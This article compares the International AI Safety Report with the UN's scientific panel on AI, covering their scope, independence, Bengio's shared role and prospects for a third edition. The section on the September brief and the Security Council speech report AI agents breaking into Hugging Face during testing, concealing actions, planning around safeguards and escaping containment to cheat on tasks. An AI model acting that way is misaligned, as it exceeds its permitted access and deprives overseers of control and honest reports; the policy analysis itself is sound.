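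The 2026 Report has a full section on biological and chemical weapons, but the UN panel gives them little more than an entry in its list of evidence gaps. The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, and that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. The ban on military subjects makes this gap harder to fix, because the panel takes it to exclude chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. Military and civilian misuse are hard to study separately, since the same model could help a government laboratory or a terrorist.

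The panel's report shows signs of haste. Its executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives the earlier year as 1940 for what is evidently the same statistic, and specifies that it applies to the United States. The evidence on AI's ability to do AI research includes a comparison of agents and human experts that the 2025 Report had already used, although the panel warns that capabilities have improved since.

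The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is also less strict about policy neutrality than the Report. According to Brookings, the co-chairs deliberately made no recommendations because they thought these would politicize the evidence. Yet the panel calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required", and it says companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, which is awkward because the panel is itself a UN body. The 2026 Report also gives advice, to developers of open-weight models, but that advice is milder.

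### The September brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on AI agents and the risk of losing human control, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. The brief covers the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. These are the three conditions in the 2026 Report.

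The members drew two lessons. The more immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more worrying one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, violate safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. Better passwords and firewalls would not solve that, because a capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against taking comfort in the uncertainty.

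The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, is broader than the 2026 Report's because it also covers cases in which people regain control without great difficulty. Bengio helped lead the work on all three documents. An official who reads that "loss of control" has or has not happened will need to check which definition the writer is using.

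The brief came out two months after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach. Bengio's team had designed Key Updates for this sort of quick response, and the analysis relied on a framework from the Report, but the brief appeared under the UN's name.

### The two bodies compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Britain, which appoints the Chair and pays for the writing | The General Assembly, with contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
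| Membership | 33 writers under the Chair for the 2026 edition, advised by nominees of 29 countries and three organizations | 40 experts from 37 countries, whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Scope | Capabilities, emerging risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Independence | The Chair and writers decide the content; governments can comment | The members decide the content; the UN does not review or approve it |
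| Length | 220 pages (2026 Report) | 58 pages (preliminary report) |
| Speed | Eight months from the start of the writers' contract to publication | Under four months for the preliminary report |
| Main audience | Policymakers, especially at the AI summits | All 193 UN member states, through the Global Dialogue |

The UN panel has better formal rules on conflicts of interest than the Report, which has no set procedure. Candidates for the panel must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The panel also includes people from the private sector, while none of the 2026 Report's writers listed an AI developer as an employer. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press argued that the panel's preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

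The panel's account of how it worked gives the number of meetings but does not explain how members settled disagreements, which Britain had asked about. It describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. UN agencies supplied nine rapporteurs, and three people at the United Nations University, who answered to the panel on content, helped with editing and drafting. The resolution asks for "appropriate Secretariat support" but does not specify how much. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

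### A division of labour

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Report partly to complement the UN panel. The panel's preliminary report covers five of the six subjects whose chapters the 2026 Report dropped: bias, the environment, privacy, market concentration and the divide between countries that develop AI and countries that do not. It mentions the sixth, copyright, only in passing. It cites the 2026 Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. A small expert body that examines the most dangerous risks in detail could work well with a larger one that relates its findings to health, schools and development.

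But the UN panel also covers all eight risks that remain in the Report's 2026 edition, although it is brief on some of them. Participants in a Brookings meeting in July welcomed the overlap. They thought the two reports' coverage of the same issues, including jobs, biosecurity and human autonomy, had helped governments in different forums agree on what the risks were.

The panel does not present itself as a partner to the Report. It describes other expert assessments as valuable but limited by their "geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". Its FAQ contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", and claims that no existing body fills the same gap, though the Report had come out in two full editions before the panel first met. So far the Report has accommodated the panel, which has not reciprocated, and there is no public agreement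 on who covers what.

### Could the panel take over?

The UN is an obvious candidate for the long-term international host that the Report still lacks. Several donors already support the UN panel, and its members serve until February 2029. The panel also has a better claim than the Report to a worldwide audience. Mila reports that the panel's co-chairs described its first report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, not only for the few countries where companies develop AI.

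Replacing the Report with the UN panel would also have drawbacks. The Report has reviewed weapons, cyberattacks and technical safeguards in far more detail than the panel has. The panel's coverage may improve, since The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes a fuller report planned for 2027. But the panel would still have to leave out military AI, and its 40 members have to agree on subjects ranging from crop forecasts to chatbots for lonely people. Each new subject leaves less time for the frontier risks that governments singled out at Bletchley.

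The panel's future is less secure than its three-year term suggests. The resolution provided no new money for the panel's secretariat and relies on voluntary contributions for additional support. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Participants at the Brookings meeting noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, so the panel could outlast the Dialogue it writes for. They also worried about the coming change in UN leadership. If Britain ended the Report because the UN had a panel, and the Assembly then failed to renew the panel, governments would have neither.

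### One chair for both

Bengio's role in both groups makes coordination easier, because he knows what each is planning. It also makes agreement between their reports weaker evidence than it looks, because he helped to lead both and one cites the other. A minister who reads in both reports that safeguards are falling behind might mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first.

Bengio has the final say on the Report, but at the UN he shares the chair with Ressa and is one of 40 members responsible for the text. Ressa also gives the panel a second public voice, with different concerns. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that at the launch Bengio spoke of deceptive AI and catastrophic harm, while Ressa warned that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". If critics dismissed the Report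 as the work of a campaigner, they would have a weaker case for saying the same of the UN panel.

Bengio's speech to the UN Security Council, which he posted two days after the September brief, suggests that the UN has become the main forum for his warnings. He named catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as global threats. The UN panel covers all three, while the 2026 Report no longer has a chapter on the economic side of concentrated power. He also described agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, which closely matches the subject of the brief.

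The speech is weaker evidence about the two institutions because he mentioned neither. He also asked for things that neither could recommend. He wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and he wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system was safe before training or deploying it. These were his own demands, but a diplomat who had received the panel's brief on Monday and heard its co-chair that week could easily have mistaken them for the panel's conclusions.

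### The prospects of a third edition

By early December 2026, neither the British government nor Bengio's team appeared to have announced a third full edition of the Report, or a date or funding for one. The closest thing to a commitment was Bengio's statement, when he introduced the 2026 Report in New Delhi on 20 February, that he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting". That is a personal promise, and he could keep it through the UN panel alone.

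At the same session, Bengio suggested a possible new role for the Report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarizes his proposal for an extra layer between the science and the legislation, in which scientists would set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing among them. This would address one of the main complaints about the Report's usefulness and distinguish a third edition from the UN's work. It would also make the neutrality rule harder to follow, since leaving out an option is a way of advising against it.

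Little time remains to produce an edition before the Geneva summit on 21 June 2027. If it took as long as the 2026 Report, work would have had to start by late October 2026. The Interim Report took only about six months, so a shorter edition is still possible if work starts almost immediately or has already started unannounced.

The web page *Preliminary Report*, from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, states that the panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. If both projects keep to their present course, delegates in Geneva a month later will have a new UN assessment and a 16-month-old one from Bengio's other team.
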